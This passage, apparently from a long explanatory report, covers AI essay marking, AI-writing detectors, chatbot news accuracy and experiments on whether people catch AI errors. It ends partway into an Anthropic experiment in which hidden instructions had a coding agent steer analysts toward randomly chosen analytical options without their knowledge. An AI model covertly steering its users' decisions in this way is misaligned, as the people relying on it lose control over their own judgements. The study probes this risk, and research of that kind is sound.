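The comparison between 1.64 and 2.61 slightly favours the machine, for a reason that takes a little arithmetic. Suppose each examiner's mark is the fair mark plus a random error, and the variance of that error (the average of its square) is *v*. The gap between two examiners contains both of their errors, so its variance is 2*v*. Now compare a third examiner with the average of those two. Her own error contributes *v*, but averaging has halved the variance of the other side to *v*/2, so the total is 1.5*v*. Typical gaps grow with the square root of the variance:

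expected gap for a third examiner = 2.61 × √(1.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.26

So a human examiner as good as the other two would have scored about 2.26 on this test, if all three err independently and by similar amounts. Gemini 3 Flash, at 1.64, is still clearly better. GPT-5.5, at 2.43, is about level with a human examiner or slightly worse, even though 2.43 is below 2.61. Habibullah and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a separate test that treated the AI as a third examiner.

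The human average is itself uncertain. Ten fixed pairs of people marked the computer vision exam, and the average gap within a pair ranged from 0.85 points to 3.55, so a student's mark depended partly on which pair received the paper. The pair that agreed most closely may have been careful or may have shared a bad habit, and it is impossible to tell which from the marks alone.

Disagreement between examiners also affects the essay results. Suppose one examiner gives an essay 68, another gives it 71, and they settle on 70, a first. A program that gives it 69 has chosen the wrong degree class, even though it came closer to the agreed mark than the examiner who gave 68. If the agreed mark had been 69 and the program had given 60, the classes would have matched despite a gap of nine marks. The figures of 63%, 53% and 35% would be easier to interpret alongside the percentage of essays that two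 examiners, marking separately, place in the same class.

Testing a program by its agreement with examiners also rewards it for copying their habits. If examiners favour long essays, a program that gives long essays higher marks will score better than one that ignores length. If the program gives credit for a clever argument that both examiners missed, the test counts that as an error. Habibullah and colleagues gave five small open-weight models extra training on about 3,900 answers that people had marked. The models then matched a human grader or did better, and the harsh opening hardly affected them. This training makes the models much more useful to a school, but it also teaches them whatever habits the graders had. An essay mark has no later outcome to check it against, so a test of agreement can show at most that a program could stand in for one of the examiners.

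### What a cheating detector measures

Teachers usually can't establish whether a chatbot wrote an essay, so detectors look for statistical traces. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI text tends to use likely words. Others are classifiers, programs trained on many examples of human and AI writing. Detectors can't provide evidence like the copied source that a plagiarism checker can show a teacher, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, so the student has nothing specific to rebut.

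Researchers can measure false positives, meaning human work that a detector flags as AI, by running detectors on texts written before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested the commercial detector GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested GPTZero and another commercial detector, Pangram, on 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false positives could still be up to about 1%, and abstracts are a different kind of writing from student essays.

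Free detectors can be far worse. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available ones on academic manuscripts by people whose first language was not English. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Binoculars flagged practically none, Fast-DetectGPT a quarter and RADAR 88%. When human editors then polished the English, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25% to 32%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%. The authorship had not changed, so the detectors were responding to style. (One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.)

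The test contained no native speakers, so it can't show whether detectors treat non-native speakers worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that several popular detectors were biased against non-native writers. The detector company Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap only on texts under 300 words. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. The evidence of this bias is therefore weaker than it was in 2023 for the better commercial detectors, but these findings may not apply to a free detector that a teacher finds online.

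A more likely problem for second-language writers is being flagged after using AI to polish their own work. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of abstracts without showing it the rest of the paper. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished older abstracts and 80% of the polished recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Such a flag is correct if a school bans all AI help, but if the school allows help with wording, it casts suspicion on an honest student. The instructions to Gemini went beyond correcting grammar, so lighter edits might be flagged less often.

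The risk remains without a detector, because people also suspect writers of using AI. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge whether essays came from AI. Of the essays the officers thought probably did, GPTZero classified about a third as human or mixed. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for the essays' measured quality and GPTZero's classification. An applicant whose writing merely sounds like AI may therefore get a lower rating without anyone accusing her of using it.

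### How many of the accused are innocent

A low false-positive rate does not guarantee that most accusations are right. Suppose 1,000 students each hand in an essay, and a chatbot wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 90 AI-written essays and 18 honest ones. If the school acts on every flag, it accuses 108 students, of whom 18, or one in six, are innocent.

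The 2% in this example is the chance that the detector flags an honest student. The one in six is the chance that a flagged student is honest, which is what a disciplinary panel needs to know. It depends heavily on how many students cheated:

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | about 20 | about 52% |
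| 100 | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| 500 | 450 | 10 | 2% |

A flag from the same detector is strong evidence in a class where half the students cheat and very weak evidence in a class where hardly anyone does. A panel seldom knows how common cheating is in the class. In the last year of the admissions data, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme forbade AI. The rate may be quite different for a low-stakes reflective essay in a small seminar.

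The assumed 90% detection rate is realistic for essays that a chatbot wrote in full. Pangram caught about 97% and GPTZero about 85% of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model write from scratch. The assumed 2% false-accusation rate is worse than the best commercial results. At a rate of 0.2%, the school in the example would wrongly accuse about two students instead of 18, but a large university would still wrongly accuse many.

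The risk of a false flag also grows with the number of essays. If each essay carried an independent 2% risk, an honest student who handed in 40 essays over a degree would have a 55% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). But the risks are not independent, because people keep their style from one essay to the next. Most honest students will probably never be flagged, and a few will be flagged several times. A panel would therefore be making a serious mistake if it treated a second flag as independent confirmation.

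Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a student accused of using AI in an essay. The detection software had already flagged one of the student's earlier essays, and the university had later agreed that no AI was involved. The student complained to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which handles student complaints in England and Wales. The adjudicator found that the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including the planning for the essay. The university then reviewed the case and found no misconduct. In another case, the adjudicator sided with an international student who had received a zero after using Grammarly, a writing assistant that the student believed the rules allowed.

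A professor at Adelphi University in New York ran an undergraduate's essay through Turnitin, which gave it an AI score of 100%, according to the legal site Mondaq. The university recorded a violation, and the student lost his internal appeal and sued. According to the law firm Steptoe, the court held in January 2026 that the finding of plagiarism was without merit, because Adelphi had failed to consider the student's evidence and so denied him a meaningful appeal. The family told Newsday that it had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, which few students could afford. The court ruled on how the university reached its decision and did not need to determine who wrote the essay.

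Turnitin advises universities that its score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", as ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reports. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay can give evidence that the score doesn't provide. In the example with 18 innocent students, the harm depends almost entirely on whether anyone asks for this evidence before deciding.

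### News answers in 2025

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest tests of news answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. In late May and early June 2025, they put 30 questions from their audiences, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each request also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

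Journalists at the broadcasters then rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, slanted wording, and context. The study covered about 3,000 answers, and its main results are based on 2,709 of them. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31%, and serious accuracy faults in 20%.

The 45% includes true answers with serious sourcing faults, such as a link to a page that doesn't contain the claim, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Gemini also raised the average considerably, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

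Many accuracy faults came from outdated information. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had serious faults in the quotations. When the BBC asked Perplexity about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham, the answer contained two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and a third that Perplexity had altered.

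The journalists may have rated some answers more strictly because they were judging competitors that use their employers' work, and because the EBU is campaigning for publishers to have more control over such use. A librarian or a well-read friend would also make mistakes about tariffs, but nobody rated people's answers under the same rules, so a useful comparison is missing.

These figures are for assistants as they were in mid-2025, when they were already improving. In a similar BBC test in December 2024, 51% of answers to the BBC's questions had a significant issue. Six months later 37% did, although the second test used only free versions of the assistants and the first included some paid ones.

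### Newer tests of news answers

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated its study with 2026 models, but other researchers have run similar tests. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they drew multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 questions in all. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90% right, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%. Some chatbots had trouble with a change of pope in 2025, but their successors could usually answer detailed questions about events from the same day.

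Multiple-choice questions are easier because a chatbot can rule out options that look wrong. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to write their own answers, as they do in normal use.

More than 70% of the mistakes came from finding no relevant article or the wrong one. A chatbot that found the right article nearly always took the right answer from it. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, against 89% to 91% in the other languages. In one case, a BBC article in Hindi stated that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10% to 12% and answered from those. A reader who opened the link would find the figure there and conclude that the answer was right. Links in general were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-5 gave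 one in 98% of its answers but came fifth for accuracy.

The chatbots did much worse when the question contained an error. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in some questions, such as who had made a statement, and the accuracy of the four chatbots they tested fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. This weakness matters because people often misremember the news. However, the researchers designed these questions to mislead, and the questions came from only four days of English-language news.

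In July 2026, journalists at the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots with a different kind of false question. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which the journalists counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The EBU study did not compare chatbots with an alternative in this way. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links did.

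The Decoder reports that an earlier NewsGuard test, in August 2025, found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time. That was up from 18% a year before, largely because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. The 2026 result looks better, but the two tests used different chatbots and claims.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is less at odds with the 95% above than it seems, because a long answer makes many claims, any of which may be wrong. If an answer makes 15 separate claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one error is 37% (1 − 0.97¹⁵).

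| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | A serious accuracy fault | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, multiple choice | February 2026 | The wrong option | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, own words | April 2026 | A wrong answer to one precise question | about 30% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Reported May 2026 | Any factual error | nearly 36% |
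| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | Not clearly debunking a false story | about 25% |

The table can't show a trend, because the later tests also asked harder questions or counted smaller faults. The 2026 chatbots' ability to handle same-day news at all is better evidence of progress. Sourcing is still a weakness. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google's search summaries cite credible sources, but that the sources fail to support nearly one in nine of the claims. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, according to NPR, and only a small fraction were invented.

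### Before anyone has read the output

In all these tests the researchers scored the AI's output, not how people responded to it. The Cambridge team recommends that a person always decide the final mark and that AI give at most a second opinion. But its results don't show whether an examiner who would have given an essay 75 will still do so after seeing that the AI suggested 68. Similarly, a detector's false-positive rate doesn't show how many professors will ask to see drafts before they report a student.

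With news, the person who could catch an error is usually the reader. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links. Even a careful answer may mislead people who stop reading early. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story concerning Ukrainian soldiers in France, it presented the story as a magazine's reporting and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the second paragraph would have come away believing the story. NPR counted the answer as a failure.

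## Experiments on whether people catch an AI's mistakes

An experiment can show what people do with an AI's wrong output after reading it. The researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors or had experts determine the right answers beforehand. They can also randomly assign what each participant sees, so a difference between groups comes either from what they saw or from chance. The main weakness is that participants usually know they are in a study, and their answers affect no real student or patient.

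### A wrong mark beside the right answer

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a survey experiment with 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject. A checklist showed which of the answer's five parts were correct, next to a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. It was too harsh for the work some teachers saw, which had four correct parts and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the work the rest saw, which had one correct part and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. Finding the error took no expertise, since anyone could count the correct parts and double the number.

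The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
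| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the gap was 0.30 points (22%) larger on the ten-point scale if teachers thought the mark came from an AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. Without adjustment, the difference was only 0.20 points, or about 14%. A small share of teachers could account for the 0.30 points. The average gap would grow by that much if ten more teachers in every hundred left the 5 untouched instead of raising it to 8, even if the other teachers' marks stayed the same.

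The label made no significant difference to lenient marks. But the estimate is imprecise, and the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. (A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the harsh and lenient cases.)

The gaps were large under both labels, which is at least as striking as the difference between the labels. Even when the harsh 5 came from a colleague, teachers ended up 1.4 points on average from a mark they could have read off the checklist, and the gaps were larger when the suggested mark was lenient. The suggested mark probably caused some of this, but how much is unknown because no group marked the work without a suggestion. A few teachers may have had their own reasons for departing from the checklist, such as rewarding effort.

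The result for harsh marks matters because language models tend to mark the best essays too low, as they did in the University of Cambridge's test. If teachers treat these low marks as the Greek teachers did, strong students could lose the most when a review leaves the machine's mark unchanged.

### Distrust without vigilance

The Greek teachers were sceptical of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they averaged about zero on whether AI can grade fairly, −1.0 on their willingness to let it grade, and −1.3 on whether this is ethically acceptable. They also rated the source of the mark less favourably when they thought it was a machine. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. A school therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will catch an AI's errors.

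Why they deferred is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence, and they attribute much of the effect, based on a statistical analysis, to how capable teachers thought the AI was. But the same teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in the harsh case too, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

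Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* states that younger, better qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The estimates point that way. Among teachers under 51, for example, the AI label widened the gap by 0.46 points, while the effect among older teachers was too small to distinguish from zero. The paper words this claim more cautiously because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap.

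Each teacher gave only one mark, in a survey that typically took about seven minutes. A teacher who used a marking program for a term would see it make mistakes and might learn to distrust particular kinds of suggestion. The sample came entirely from Greece and was older and more highly educated than Greek teachers in general. Real essays also come without a checklist. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity and time pressure could make teachers rely more on the program or think more independently, and their experiment doesn't show which.

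### Help that works mainly when the AI is right

The Greek experiment used only wrong marks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied an AI that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They were looking for complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. For this to happen, the two must make different mistakes, and there must be some way of telling whose answer to use.

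The researchers put 1,886 questions on facts, science, long texts and detecting deceptive behaviour to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions used to test ways of combining human and model answers, the model got 68.9% right. People got 49.9% right, even when the researchers took the majority answer of several participants. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of these questions. The best rule for choosing between the two answers got 69.3% right, 0.4 points more than the model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

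The researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for some of the questions it was least confident about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's first answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

The model was right on about 38% of the questions, so the 17.4-point gain on those questions contributed about 6.6 points (0.38 × 17.4), or two-thirds of the overall gain of 9.9. The help therefore improved results mostly on questions where a person could have done just as well by copying the model, and much less on those where the model was wrong.

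Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which may be too strong a word, since seeing a wrong answer didn't lower people's accuracy on average. But people tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. They missed some errors that the information on their screen could have helped them fix. On tedious questions, they also used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

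The comparison used only 122 questions, so the 5.3-point difference is consistent with either a moderate benefit or none. The participants were not experts, and the model was far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. A newer model would make fewer errors, but they might be harder for a layperson to notice.

### When experts have a better machine

Even experts don't always combine their own judgement with an AI's successfully. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients. In some cases the radiologists saw only the X-ray, and in others they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared these assessments with the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

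The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave probabilities without written reasons. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them could have improved by copying it. Yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so the radiologists could make good use of some extra information.

The radiologists did take the AI into account, because their own estimates moved towards its estimates. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes: the radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight, and they treated those estimates as independent of their own although both came largely from the same image.

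A hypothetical example shows how the second mistake can do harm. Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the chance of disease at 50%. An AI examines the same shadow and also gives 50%. If the AI found nothing that she missed, the chance is still 50%. But suppose she treats its estimate as independent evidence. The shadow had raised the odds of disease from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of nine, and she now multiplies them by nine again. The odds become 9:1, so she is 90% sure that the patient has the disease.

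A teacher grading an essay could make the same mistake. If an impressive vocabulary has swayed both her and the grading program towards a 7, the program's score gives her little extra evidence that the essay deserves a 7, but she may still feel that her score has been confirmed.

Unlike the Greek teachers, who accepted too many of a machine's errors, participants in a fact-checking experiment rejected too much good advice. The economist Alex Moehring, who also worked on the radiology experiment, described the study in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025). People judged whether statements were true after seeing an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. Moehring attributes this mainly to people's overconfidence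 in their own information.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually consider small. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved choosing between options than on those that involved creating something, such as text.

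Most of those experiments used systems that are now obsolete, and AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, reviewers should now make results worse more often. But a reviewer and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still make better decisions than the school or hospital made before it had the AI.

### Explanations that persuade

People often suggest that an AI should explain its recommendations so that a person can check the reasoning and reject bad answers. This assumes that explanations for wrong answers are less convincing. Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so the assumption needs testing.

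*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compared how people screen ideas for an innovation contest with and without AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a global health challenge. One group worked without AI, a second saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An independent panel of experts set the standard for judging the screeners' decisions.

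*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports results from a newer version of the paper. AI recommendations without explanations improved the screeners' decisions. With explanations, the screeners followed the AI more often but decided no better than people without AI. They were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and so turned down more ideas that the panel would have advanced. The paper concludes that the screeners relied on the explanations instead of checking the recommendations.

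An earlier analysis of the same experiment found that screeners with AI help outperformed unaided screeners, whether or not the AI's recommendations came with written explanations. The claim that explanations removed the benefit therefore depends on how the researchers analysed the data. In both analyses, explanations made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone.

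The wrong rejections resemble the harsh marks in Greece, since people accepted the machine's harsh judgements more readily than its generous ones. Perhaps a negative verdict looks rigorous, or people find a rejection easier to defend than an approval. An organisation is also less likely to discover a wrong rejection than a wrong approval, because it seldom hears again about an idea it turned down.

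An explanation's effect can also depend on who reads it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested how 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4%, more than an answer alone did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% without one. The explanations also often made laypeople more confident in wrong answers.

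The physicians were harder to mislead. AI help improved their accuracy by 17.7% with an explanation and 25.8% without one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Explanations helped them judge when they were likely to be right, which is useful if doctors ask for a second opinion when they are uncertain. The lead author, Orson Xu, concludes in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

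Explanations may not help even experts detect a biased AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In the original 2023 paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues also reported a loss of 11.3 points when the biased AI gave no explanation, so the explanations did little to prevent the harm.

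### A case in which explanations helped

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found a clear benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4, either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

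Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their other figures only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the bare diagnosis. They followed the ranked list's wrong first answer 80% of the time, so the reasoning looks protective only when compared with the list. Part of the benefit may also have come from better advice. The model got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a bare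 diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. When the researchers looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every form, they found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning. But this left out many of the cases where AI help mattered most.

The experiment also shows that rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. The step-by-step advice was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and radiologists rejected it in 6% to 9% of those, or about one case to one and a half. They also rejected it in nearly three of the four cases where it was wrong. Correcting all of those would have made them more accurate than the model, but the model alone outperformed every group. The radiologists must therefore have found the correct diagnosis in fewer than one and a half of the four cases on average, and often replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

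An explanation can also lead people to override an AI for poor reasons. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which some explanations highlighted gender and others highlighted information relevant to the task. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

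The effort of checking may account for some of these differences. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task itself. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. If a note points out that an essay confuses two treaties in its third paragraph, the teacher can check it by reading that paragraph, but to check a note that praises the essay's "clear structure", she has to read the whole essay. A newspaper summary is also easier to check when each claim links to a sentence in the article, although the links won't show the editor what the summary left out.

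### Measuring both kinds of mistake

An experiment that measures only one kind of mistake can make a bad safeguard look good. Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so the experiment could detect overreliance but not underreliance. A teacher who ignored every suggestion and marked from the checklist would have had a perfect score, but might waste time or even add errors with a program whose marks were usually right.

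Suppose a program suggests 100 marks, 80 right and 20 wrong. Its reviewers accept 15 of the wrong marks and replace 4 of the right ones with wrong ones. The school then adds a warning about AI errors, after which they accept only 8 wrong marks but replace 16 right ones with wrong ones. A study of overreliance would report that the warning had cut it almost in half. Yet even if the reviewers corrected every wrong mark they rejected, wrong marks would have risen from 19 to 24. As in the earlier model of review, the result depends on how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, how often they replace right ones with wrong ones, and what share of the outputs are wrong.

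Researchers often set the AI's error rate in an experiment. In the skin study, explanations changed laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and by −21.1% when it was wrong. If these figures are percentage points, explanations from an AI that is wrong in a fifth of cases would raise accuracy by about 6.5 points (0.8 × 13.4 − 0.2 × 21.1). If the AI were wrong in half of cases, they would lower it by about 3.9 points. The same people, behaving the same way, would appear to benefit from the explanations in one experiment and be harmed by them in the other. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, and anyone who wants to apply those results needs to know how often their own system is wrong.

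Agreement with the AI is also a poor measure of its influence. Imagine a reviewer who gives final answers that match 15 of an AI's 20 wrong ones. This looks like severe overreliance, but she might have given 12 of those answers anyway, because she and the AI find the same questions hard. In that case the AI cost her only three right answers. To find out, researchers can ask people to answer alone, show them the advice, and let them revise. They can then count how often people abandon a right answer for wrong advice and how often they keep a wrong answer despite right advice. (Committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so some designers use it as a safeguard.)

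Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for studies that measured whether people followed AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Only 22 of 729 search results met their criteria. Attempts to improve reliance, such as adding explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they offer limited guidance about experienced teachers or editors. Surveys of trust can't replace such studies, because people can trust a system and still check it, or distrust it and still defer to it, as the Greek teachers did.

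*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared two kinds of decision support in an experiment with 290 people. One recommended an answer, and the other helped people weigh evidence about possible answers. People performed equally well with both, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before reaching a conclusion, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

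In a school, such a shift could determine who is harmed by the errors. Suppose two disciplinary panels each get 20 cases wrong out of 1,000. The first accuses 5 honest students and misses 15 cheaters, while the second accuses 15 and misses 5. Both panels are 98% accurate, but the second wrongly accuses three times as many students.

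## Experiments on choices with more than one defensible answer

The experiments on planted errors needed a right answer, which a checklist or a panel of experts supplied. Many everyday decisions have no single right answer. The editor summarising the library story could open with the money the council would save or with the petition against the closures, and good editors would differ. If a model suggests the savings and she agrees, we can't call that overreliance, because neither opening is wrong. Her agreement doesn't show that the model influenced her either, since she might have opened with the savings anyway.

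A researcher can still measure influence by tossing a coin to decide which option the AI favours. Let *a* be the share of editors who open with the savings when the AI favours the savings, and *b* the share who do so when it favours the petition. The two groups differ only by chance, so *a* − *b* is the effect of the AI's preference. It is zero if editors ignore the AI and 100 percentage points if they all follow it. The researcher can then ask the editors to explain their choices and see whether any mention the AI.

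### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* They had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes and runs programs on a user's instructions, to work out whether a farming cooperative should extend an advice service to all its farms or close it.

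About 40% of the fictional cooperative's members had signed up for the service. Its board wanted to keep the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Each analyst therefore had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who took the option their agent favoured |
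|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How much each farm counts | Every farm equally | In proportion to its production | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in farms with and without the service | Direct comparison, adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those that signed up | All members | 81% |

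Such a choice can reverse a decision even when every calculation is correct, as an invented example shows. Suppose 80 small farms produce a fifth of the cooperative's crops and gain 6% from the advice, while 20 large farms produce the rest and gain 1%. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 5% (0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1) and the board should extend the service. If farms count in proportion to production, the average gain is 2% (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) and the board should close it.

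For each analyst, a separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each choice, and a fifth decided which final recommendation it would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to raise its preferred option when the choice came up and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips.

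### How far the analysts followed

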